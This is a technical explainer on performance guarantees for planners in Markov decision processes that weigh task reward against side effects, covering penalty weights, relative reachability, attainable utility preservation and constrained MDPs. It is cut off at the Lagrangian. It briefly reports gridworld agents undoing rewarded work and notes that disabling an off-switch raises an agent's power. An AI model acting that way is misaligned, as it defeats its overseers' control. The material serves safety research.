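# Performance guarantees for planning that trades task reward against side effects in Markov decision processes

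## The planning problem and what a performance guarantee says

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step, where what happens next depends partly on chance. Planning in an MDP means working out in advance which action to take in every situation so that the total reward is as high as possible. The reward usually covers only the task, so a plan that earns a high reward can still do damage, as when a delivery robot dirties a carpet or a fast car sprays a pedestrian. Avoiding such damage tends to take extra time. A performance guarantee for a planner that weighs the task against the damage is a proven bound on how much task performance it gives up, how much damage it does, or both.

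### The model

*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) defines an MDP as having a set of states and a set of actions for each state. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The MDP also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that P depends only on the current state and action. For example, how a robot reached a corridor makes no difference to where it goes next, unless the designer includes that history in the state.

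A policy, π, gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities with which to take the available actions. A policy that never randomises is deterministic. The task value of a policy is the expected discounted total of its reward:

V_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The expectation averages over randomness in both the transitions and the policy. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.95 a reward twenty steps away counts about 0.36 times as much as one received now. The weights sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 20 in this case and is called the effective planning horizon. Discounting seems less arbitrary if γ is the probability that the run continues for another step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that discounted and finite-horizon formulations are equivalent when the length of the run is geometrically distributed.

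Harm gets the same treatment. If c(s, a) ≥ 0 is the harm that action a does in state s, then the side-effect cost of a policy is

V_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that a limit on this quantity is one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that improve their policies from experience). They attribute its popularity to the two values having the same form, so the same mathematics applies to both.

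### What counts as a side effect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes negative side effects as undesirable effects of an agent's actions that the agent's model leaves out. It defines them formally using a trajectory ζ, which is a finite sequence of states and actions, and a function N(ζ, E), which gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in environment E. A side effect is Markovian if the trajectory consists of a single state and action, so that the harm appears immediately after the action, as when an agent pushes a dirty box onto a clean rug. If a floor's varnish gives way on the third crossing, the side effect is non-Markovian because no single crossing accounts for the harm.

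This matters for any bound on V_c, because V_c adds up harm step by step. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method for learning penalties from feedback cannot handle a trajectory whose penalty can't be split into penalties for individual steps. A designer can often fix the problem by adding information to the state, for instance a count of crossings, though this makes the model larger.

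A side effect is avoidable in an environment if some policy completes the task with N = 0 on every trajectory it can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. In the first, a vase stands on the shortest path from A to B, and an agent can walk around it and arrive a little later. In the second, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Few people would call the broken eggs a side effect, since breaking them is part of the task, but a blanket rule against irreversible change would forbid making the omelette as well as breaking the vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an overview of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, gives a case where a side effect is both unwanted and unavoidable, because every road to a car's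 destination has puddles.

Under this definition, a side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task without it, however long that takes. A user whose robot needs ten times as long to go around a rug may well prefer some dirt on it.

The overview classifies side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity (whether chance decides if they occur), observability, and whether they stop the agent from finishing its task. Several of these can be included in the number c(s, a). Severe harm makes it larger, and for harm that occurs only sometimes, it is the size of the harm times its probability. Reversibility is harder to include, because a sum puts permanent harm, such as a broken vase, on the same scale as reversible harm, such as a muddy floor. Nobody can check a bound on harm that can't be observed. Saisubramanian and colleagues confine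 their methods to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, which is a sensible restriction for methods that trade harm against time.

### Two routes to the goal

In a simplified version of the box-pushing task, a robot has to push a box to a goal by one of two routes. The short route takes 10 minutes and soils a rug once, so V_r = −10 and V_c = 1. The long route takes 16 minutes and soils nothing, so V_r = −16 and V_c = 0. Avoiding the side effect therefore takes 6 extra minutes.

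Both figures are discounted totals, so they are smaller than the actual run times in minutes. With γ = 0.95 and one minute per step, the values Saisubramanian and colleagues use in their experiments, a discounted cost of 10 corresponds to a run of 13 or 14 minutes and a cost of 16 to a run of 31 or 32. A robot that stands still forever has a discounted cost of 20. Harm is discounted too. If the rug is five steps from the start, soiling it counts for 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 of its undiscounted value, so one unit of harm here means one soiling as discounted on the short route.

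The robot can also randomise at the start. If it takes the short route with probability p, then

V_r = −16 + 6p and V_c = p.

A fair coin gives V_r = −13 and V_c = 0.5. That both values are straight-line functions of p is a special case of something more general, and the tool that brings it out is the occupancy measure. For a policy π this is the table of numbers

x(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

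where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. Both values are then weighted sums over all states and actions, V_r = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and V_c = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a).

The advantage of using x is that value is linear in it. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out that value is not a linear function of the policy. This is because probabilities at successive decisions multiply. For example, a robot that turns left with probability one half at each of two corners makes both left turns in a quarter of its runs. Using x avoids this problem because x already includes these products.

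Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The condition that Liu and Li give is a conservation law. For every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where α(s′) is the probability that the run starts in s′ and the right-hand sum runs over all states and actions. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Every table that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, and dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability of each action. (Where the total is zero the policy never reaches the state, and any action will do.) Since the equations are linear, the occupancy measures of a finite MDP form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Finding the best policy becomes a linear program: maximise a weighted sum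 over that solid.

Some papers, including *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), multiply the occupancy measure by 1−γ so that its entries add up to 1 instead of 1/(1−γ). When γ = 0.95, a bound on a sum over the rescaled entries is twenty times smaller than the equivalent bound on the original entries.

### Four choices

A claim that a planner has "guaranteed performance" means little unless we know which quantity the bound covers, what it compares that quantity with, in what sense the bound holds, and when.

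A performance guarantee can bound the loss of task value, as in "the expected task cost is at most 12 minutes", or the side-effect cost, as in "the expected harm is at most 0.5". A bound on one does not limit the other. For example, a robot that keeps within two minutes of the fastest delivery may soil the rug nearly every time, while a robot that stands still does no harm (V_c = 0) but never delivers anything. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and cap its loss with a slack, whereas the constrained problems in the survey by Wachi and colleagues put a budget on the harm. Bounding both is a stronger requirement, and there may be no policy that meets it.

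How good a policy looks can depend heavily on the reference it is compared with. A robot that always takes the long route loses 6 minutes against the best unconstrained policy, which is to take the short route. If the owner tolerates an expected harm of at most 0.5, the best feasible policy (the best one within that limit) is to choose the route by a fair coin flip, and the robot loses 3 minutes against it. If the owner's previous robot also took the long route, the loss against that baseline policy is zero. A guarantee of losing at most 3 minutes against the best feasible policy therefore holds for this robot, even though it takes 60% longer than the short route would, in discounted minutes.

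Bounds also differ in the sense in which they hold. "On average at most one delivery in ten soils the rug" is a bound in expectation. "Each delivery has at least a 90% chance of leaving the rug clean throughout" is a bound in probability. "No delivery soils the rug" covers every run. The first two are equivalent when there is one rug and each delivery soils it at most once, but in general they differ. Wachi and colleagues relate them by showing that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A cap on the expected count therefore caps the probability as well, but a cap on the probability does not put the same cap on the expected count. If a robot gets stuck in one run out of a hundred and crosses the rug fifty times in that run, but avoids it in all the others, the expected count is 0.5 even though the chance of any harm is only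 1%.

The inequality also needs an undiscounted count. With γ = 0.95, harm at step 30 adds only about a fifth of its size to V_c, so the discounted cost can be low even when an accident late in the run is likely. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a robot that has to stay in a safe region over a whole horizon, a suitable limit on expected cost can imply the limit on probability, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

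A small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much a bound on expected damage can differ from a bound on the damage in every run. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and after a move to the right there is no further reward or damage. If every run must stay within 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but under the randomised policy one run in six does no damage and about 13% of runs do more than 10 units.

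Authors also use "with high probability" to describe the chance that the data used to estimate a model were representative. A 95% guarantee of this kind is about the estimate, and the harm it bounds may still be an average over runs.

Finally, guarantees differ in when they apply. "The plan has an expected harm of 0.5 according to the model" can be checked by arithmetic. "The robot's expected harm on the real floor is at most 0.6, provided the model's probabilities are nearly right" is a claim about deployment, and it depends heavily on the proviso. "Expected harm stays below the limit in every delivery from the first day, while the robot is still learning the floor" is harder still to guarantee. The survey table by Wachi and colleagues records which methods guarantee safety during training and which only after learning has converged. Among the online methods for a limit on expected total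 cost, it lists only DOPE as safe during training. Side effects add a further difficulty because they are defined as lying outside the agent's model, so a planner cannot compute V_c for any plan until somebody supplies c. For language-model agents, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly asked about unwanted effects at evaluation time. Such tests provide evidence about a finished system but do not by themselves provide a bound.

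### The guarantees on a plot

With harm on the horizontal axis and task value on the vertical one, the short route (S), the long route (L) and the fair coin (M) lie on a straight line.

```
 V_r
 −10 |                                   S
 −11 |                             *
 −12 |                       *
 −13 |                 M
 −14 |           *
 −15 |     *
 −16 L
     +-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+  V_c
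     0    1/6   1/3   1/2   2/3   5/6    1
```

Points higher up or further left on the plot are better. The line is the Pareto front, the set of points from which no policy can improve one value without worsening the other. Wasteful policies, such as waiting at the start before setting out, lie below it. Minutes and dirty rugs can be plotted this way even though they have no common unit.

Larger problems have fronts of the same general shape. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that the achievable values form a convex polytope with deterministic policies at its corners, and that with two objectives the front joins neighbouring corners by straight lines. The proof assumes that a run can start in any state, which isn't true of a robot that always starts in the same place, but with two routes the result is easy to check by hand. *Computing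 the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also finds a continuous, piecewise linear front for long-run averages. If the building had a third route that took 12 minutes and did 0.5 units of harm, its point would lie directly above M, and the front would bend at that point.

A guarantee in expectation, for the computed plan, picks out a region of this plot.

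| Guarantee | Region | Mixtures that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Task value within 2 minutes of the best unconstrained policy | V_r ≥ −12 | p ≥ 2/3 |
| Harm at most 0.5 | V_c ≤ 0.5 | p ≤ 1/2 |
| Harm at most 0.5, and task value within 1 minute of the best feasible policy | V_c ≤ 0.5 and V_r ≥ −14 | 1/3 ≤ p ≤ 1/2 |
| No worse than the long route in task value or harm | V_c ≤ 0 and V_r ≥ −16 | p = 0 |
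| Harm at most 0.5, and task value within 2 minutes of the best unconstrained policy | V_c ≤ 0.5 and V_r ≥ −12 | none |

A bound on task loss allows only the points above a horizontal line, and a bound on harm allows only those to the left of a vertical line. Bounding both leaves a corner, which may lie entirely above the front, as in the last row, so that no policy meets both bounds. The comparison with the long route leaves a single point because that baseline is already on the front. A baseline below the front would leave room to reduce both task loss and harm.

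The other senses and times are harder to show on the plot, because each point is a pair of expectations under one model. M has an expected harm of 0.5, but no single delivery under the coin does half a unit of harm, because each one either soils the rug or leaves it clean. If the limit of 0.5 has to hold on every run, M is ruled out, as is every other mixture that ever uses the short route, and only L remains. An error in the model moves the points. If the box slips on the long route more often than the designer thought, the real L lies below the planned one, and a guarantee for deployment has to hold wherever the real point lies.

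## Charging a penalty for side effects

The simplest way to make a planner weigh harm against task reward is to set a price on harm. The penalty weight λ is the amount of task reward charged for one unit of side-effect cost, and the planner looks for a policy that maximises

V_r(π) − λV_c(π).

This is an ordinary MDP with reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a), so any standard planning method can solve it, and at least one of the best policies is deterministic. In the delivery example, the short route scores −10 − λ and the long route scores −16, so the robot takes the short route if λ is below 6 and the long route if λ is above 6. When λ is 6 minutes per soiling, both routes score −16. A policy that takes the short route with probability p also scores (−16 + 6p) − 6p = −16, so no value of λ makes the fair coin, or any other mixture of the two routes, the only best policy.

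### What a fixed weight guarantees

Call the chosen policy π_λ. No policy has a higher penalised score, so for every policy π

V_r(π_λ) − λV_c(π_λ) ≥ V_r(π) − λV_c(π).

The guarantees come from putting particular policies in place of π. Let π_safe be the policy with the lowest side-effect cost or, if several tie, the one among them with the highest task value. (Standing still also does no harm, but comparing with it would give a weaker bound.) Rearranging gives

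V_c(π_λ) ≤ V_c(π_safe) + [V_r(π_λ) − V_r(π_safe)] / λ.

The chosen policy therefore does at most as much harm as the safest policy, plus the task value it gains over that policy divided by λ. Now let π_task be the policy that does best at the task when harm counts for nothing. The same inequality becomes

V_r(π_task) − V_r(π_λ) ≤ λ[V_c(π_task) − V_c(π_λ)],

so the task loss is at most λ times the side-effect cost saved.

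Both right-hand sides contain π_λ, so we can't evaluate them until we solve the problem, and then we can compute V_r(π_λ) and V_c(π_λ) directly. To get bounds in advance, we can replace V_r(π_λ) with V_r(π_task), which is at least as large, and V_c(π_λ) with V_c(π_safe), which is no larger. With λ = 10, this gives at most 0 + 6/10 = 0.6 soilings and a task loss of at most 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 minutes. The robot actually takes the long route, soils nothing and loses 6 minutes.

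| λ | Bound on soilings | Bound on minutes lost | Route taken | Actual soilings | Actual minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | short | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5 | short | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 10 | long | 0 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 40 | long | 0 | 6 |

A higher weight tightens the bound on harm and loosens the bound on task loss. The 40-minute bound on task loss in the last row is far too loose. π_λ cannot do less harm than π_safe, so the inequality for π_safe implies that π_λ does at least as well at the task. Its task loss is therefore at most 6 minutes for every λ.

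Even the advance bounds require solving two other MDPs, one for π_task and one for π_safe. A designer who has solved neither can still get a bound from the effective planning horizon. The robot loses one unit of reward per minute until it delivers, so V_r lies between −20 and 0, and the robot's harm exceeds that of the safest policy by at most 20/λ. With λ = 10, this bound allows two soilings, which is more than the short route causes. Guaranteeing at most half a soiling this way requires λ = 40, although any λ above 6 would have been enough.

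Another guarantee needs no comparison policy. If a policy π does no more harm than π_λ, then λV_c(π) ≤ λV_c(π_λ), and the first inequality gives V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π_λ). The penalised policy therefore has the highest task reward among policies that do no more harm than it does. Everett published the general result in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. As Brooks and Geoffrion restate it in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, the result holds for arbitrary real-valued functions on an arbitrary set and for any number of limited resources, each with its own nonnegative weight.

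Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is correct, but he did not claim that it finds a solution to every problem. Suppose an owner wants the best policy with at most 0.5 expected soilings. Whatever value of λ the owner tries (here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per expected soiling), the result will be a policy with 1 soiling, a policy with 0 soilings, or a tie between the two.

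The gap matters more if the robot is not allowed to randomise. Suppose a third route takes 14 minutes and does 0.5 units of harm. It is the best of the three routes within the limit, but it scores −14 − 0.5λ, which is below the better of −10 − λ and −16 at every weight, so no penalty weight makes it the best choice. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* establishes a similar restriction for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, where multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is a corner of the convex set defined by the linear constraints. Another reply to Everett, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objects that when the objective is nonconvex, there may be no visible way to combine the solutions for different multipliers into a good approximate solution. In an MDP with randomised policies, they can be combined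 by tossing a coin to choose between them. Tossing a fair coin between the 10-minute and 16-minute routes takes 13 minutes on average, which is faster than the 14-minute route for the same expected harm.

### Relative reachability

All of this takes c(s, a) as given. When nobody has listed the side effects, a designer can use a general measure of how much the agent has changed its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a weighted deviation from the reward at every step:

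r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

(They write β for the weight.) Here s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far the actual state departs from it.

Their deviation measure depends on which states the agent can still get to. Let ρ(x, y) be the largest expected value, over all policies, of γ_ρᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to reach state y from state x and γ_ρ is a discount factor for reachability. If γ_ρ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

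d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max( ρ(s′ₜ, s) − ρ(sₜ, s), 0 ).

Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken, which gives 20 states. With γ_ρ = 1, breaking one vase makes 10 of them unreachable, so d = 0.5, and breaking both makes 15 unreachable, so d = 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, would be 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

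The choice of baseline also affects behaviour. If s′ is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. In one of the gridworlds (small simulated rooms divided into squares) that Krakovna and colleagues built, such an agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. If s′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for doing. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

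The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. It compares the result of the latest action with the result of doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also simulates doing nothing from both resulting states and compares the outcomes. In the experiments, relative reachability with this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world where the shortest path wedges a box into a corner.

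### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could obtain after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

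penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), with scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could have achieved by waiting. The absolute value is used so that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that.

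Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary functions by default, though five were enough in the world with the box. The version that plans nine steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five gridworlds. Relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent never acts, failed in the off-switch world and in a version of the world with the vase on the belt. The comparison mostly tests the choice of baseline and the use of the absolute value, and Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five if it used their design choices.

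The weight has a narrow useful range. In these worlds an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after which it can't earn any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the scale, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. The agent never reaches the goal if λ is above 1, and it pushes the box into the corner if λ is too small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That order makes sense because a higher weight never gives a higher measured penalty, which follows from adding the first inequality for one weight to the same inequality for another.

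### From the measured penalty to the harm

The bounds derived above apply to both measures if the penalty depends only on the current state and action. AUP with fixed auxiliary values meets this condition, and so does stepwise relative reachability once we average over the next state. A penalty measured against the baseline in which the agent never acts does not meet it, unless the designer adds the baseline's state to the model. But the bounds limit only the expected total of the measured penalty, which can differ a lot from the harm people care about.

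If the delivery robot can wash the rug, for example, soiling it puts no state permanently out of reach, so undiscounted relative reachability assigns it a penalty of zero. A bound of 0.6 on the measured total would permit a dirty rug on every delivery. Krakovna and colleagues describe another gap. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills. Because the coffee also spills in this do-nothing baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it while driving.

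If the harm c(s, a) is at most κ · m(s, a) for every state and action, where m is the measured penalty and κ is a known constant, then V_c ≤ κV_m, so a bound on the penalty also gives a bound on the harm. Proving that c ≤ κ · m requires the knowledge of side effects that these measures were meant to replace. *Conservative Agency* proves that learning converges and that rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, given a suitable choice of scale or a matching change in λ, but it does not try to prove this inequality.

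The experiments also rely on hidden knowledge. For each penalty in each gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a performance function hidden from the agent. That function already counted the side effect, so the results show that a good weight exists in each world but are weak evidence that a designer could find it without knowing what to avoid.

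*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes the choice of the penalty weight λ in its guarantee. It generalises AUP from auxiliary values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation with conformal methods, which use observed errors to keep an error rate near a target. The guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of decisions. This is much closer to what an owner wants than a bound on lost reachability, but it does not rule out a bad outcome early on.

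### When keeping options open is optimal

A penalty on lost options can also be the solution to a well-defined problem. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study a game in which an agent starts work before it knows its true reward function. That function is drawn from a known probability distribution, and a human reveals it later. Until then, the agent has to choose actions that do well on average across the possible reward functions. They prove that the agent's expected value splits into the average reward it collects before the human reveals the function and its ability to pursue whatever goal it then receives.

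If the human has the same chance p of revealing R at every step, the agent's best behaviour before the correction is the solution of an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1−p)γ and reward

R̄(sᵢ) − [p/(1−p)] · E_R[ E[V*_R(s′ᵢ)] − V*_R(sᵢ) ].

R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, V*_R(s) is the best achievable value from state s under R, and s′ᵢ is the state at step i under a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The factor p/(1−p) serves as λ, where p is the chance that the human corrects the agent at each step. It is about 0.11 when p is 10% and 1 when p is 50%, so an agent that expects an early correction should give more weight to staying able to do well under the possible reward functions.

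The result needs strong assumptions. The agent has to see the full state and know the distribution of reward functions. These functions must be bounded and depend only on the state. The human has to reveal R all at once, at a time unrelated to anything the agent has done, and the agent must learn nothing about R before then. A person who complains when they see a dirty rug breaks the last two conditions.

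The formula also differs from AUP in its baseline term, which follows a fixed policy from the starting state. This term is the same whatever the agent does, so it does not affect which policy is best. In AUP and stepwise relative reachability, the baseline branches off from the state the agent has reached, so it depends on the agent's earlier actions and can change the best policy. Taking absolute values or ignoring gains gives the baseline further influence. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

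They also drew 1,000 random reward functions, switched the agent to each one after ten steps, and compared AUP with an agent that had pursued only the original reward. AUP did better on 780 of the 1,000 in the world with the box but on only 493 in a world with a pacing human. The second result is poor, because the auxiliary functions came from the same kind of random draw as the test functions, which if anything should have favoured AUP.

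### Preferences that no weight expresses

Some policies are not optimal under any weight the designer could choose. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) gives an example with four states, two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, and two actions, stay and leave. States 1 and 2 form one pair, and states 3 and 4 another. If w₁ is below 1/3, the best policy leaves state 1 for state 2, and if w₁ is above 1/3, it leaves state 2 for state 1. (Rewards of (2, 0) per step in state 1 and (0, 1) per step in state 2 would produce this.) Staying in both states is optimal only at w₁ = 1/3, where it ties with leaving. For states 3 and 4 the tie is at w₁ = 2/3, so no single weight makes staying in all four states optimal.

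Yet a lexicographic MDP (LMDP), which ranks objectives strictly, returns this policy if the first objective has priority in states 1 and 3 and the second has priority in states 2 and 4. The example depends on that switch in priorities and on requiring one policy to suit all four starting states. A robot that always starts in state 1 would stay there under any w₁ above 1/3, so the conflict would never arise.

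*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a limit that remains even when the ranking is the same everywhere. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. Expected-utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is the catastrophe and A and B are safe, any gamble that includes C is worse than B, and the gamble that leaves it out is just A, which is better than B. No gamble matches B, so continuity fails and no single number can represent the preference. They prove that, if the other standard axioms hold, two numbers compared in strict order are enough, first the probability of staying safe and then, if that is equal, the expected utility given safety.

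With any penalty weight, some risk of harm is worth taking. At λ = 1,000, a robot will accept up to a 0.6% chance of one unit of harm to save 6 minutes. Ranking harm avoidance strictly above time would rule out that trade, but Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict rankings suit only objectives that people refuse to trade off, which may be less common in practice.

They also note that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough λ always selects a policy that does the task best among those that cause the least harm. With only the short and long routes, any λ above 6 is large enough. If the building also had an 11-minute route with a 1% chance of soiling the rug, λ would have to exceed 5/0.01 = 500. If that chance were one in a million, λ would have to exceed 5 million. The designer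 therefore has to know the smallest risk in the model before choosing λ.

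## Capping side effects with a budget

A penalty weight fixes the price of harm and leaves the amount of harm to the solver. A budget does the reverse. The designer chooses d, the largest side-effect cost to allow, and the planner looks for a policy that

maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP (CMDP). It can have several limits, each with its own cost function and budget. If the model is right, a solution has an expected harm of at most d, and no other policy within the budget does better at the task. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that stating limits is often much simpler than choosing weights, because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the resulting harm. For example, an owner may know how many dirty rugs are too many but not how many minutes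 a clean rug is worth.

### The linear program

Both values are weighted sums over the occupancy measure x, so a CMDP is a linear program. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* takes the program from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Without the rescaling by 1−γ, it reads

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′ (flow),
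- Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d (budget),
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The program differs from the one for an ordinary MDP only in its budget constraint. The solver returns a table x*, and dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot sets d = 0.2, or one soiling in five deliveries on average. The robot leaves the start once and never comes back, so the flow equation for the start is x(start, short) + x(start, long) = 1. Those two entries are the probabilities of the two routes, and they determine the rest of the table. With p for the probability of the short route, the program shrinks to

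maximise −10p − 16(1 − p) subject to 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.2.

The solution is p = 0.2, so the robot takes the long route with probability 0.8. Its expected task time is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 16 = 14.8 minutes, which is 4.8 minutes more than the short route and 1.2 minutes less than the long one.

Backward induction is the usual way to solve an ordinary MDP with a fixed end. It starts from the last step and picks the best action in each state using the values of the states that can follow. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that backward induction cannot find the optimal policy under a budget, because that policy may have to randomise. The budget also links states that no single run visits together. How much dirt is acceptable in the east corridor depends on how much the policy causes in the west corridor, and the values of later states don't include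 that information.

The program has a variable for every state and action, which becomes a burden in large models. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, describe an algorithm called I-dual that avoids much of the work. It solves the program for the few states it has generated so far, with optimistic estimates of the task cost and harm that lie beyond them. It then expands the states at the edge that the current solution reaches, and repeats. The result is still optimal if the estimates never exceed the true costs. (Miura and colleagues use it to solve problems with slack on the task as a series of constrained ones.)

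### Why the policy has to randomise

A robot that cannot randomize between routes can stay within d = 0.2 only by always taking the long route, which takes 1.2 minutes longer on average than the best randomized choice within the budget. At d = 0.99 the long route is still the only deterministic choice within the budget, but randomizing would reduce the expected time to 10.06 minutes, so the robot loses 5.94 minutes out of a possible 6. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, also shows with a two-state example that requiring a deterministic policy can lose as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

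An optimal policy needs little randomisation, however. A linear program that has a solution has one at a corner, and a corner has at most as many nonzero entries as the program has constraints (leaving aside x ≥ 0). This program has one constraint for each state and one for the budget. Every state that the robot visits needs at least one nonzero entry, which leaves at most one extra, so the robot chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The proof covers countably many states.

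A stationary policy that randomises at a doorway makes a new random choice every time the robot passes through, which could be any number of times in a run. The same work shows that another kind of optimal policy randomises only before a certain step and is deterministic and stationary from then on, and that the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation along any run.

Some owners will not accept a randomised policy. Szepesvári observes that randomisation is hard to justify when somebody has to explain or answer for a decision. But Feinberg proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the model.

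The proof embeds a famous hard problem, which is to decide whether a map of N junctions and one-way streets has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. Szepesvári gives a short version with two limits, and it also works with one. Let each departure from the depot earn one unit of reward and do one unit of harm. A deterministic policy always takes the same street out of a junction, so the robot either never returns to the depot or returns every m steps, for some m no larger than N. If it returns, both values equal

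1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ),

which is larger for shorter loops. Now set the budget at 1/(1 − γᴺ). Every loop shorter than N breaks it, so the best deterministic policy earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) if the map has a Hamiltonian cycle and only 1 if it has none. Anyone who could find that policy quickly could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. Allowing the coin removes the difficulty, because computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

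### The price of the budget

The multiplier λ reappears when we move the budget into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ[V_c(π) − d],

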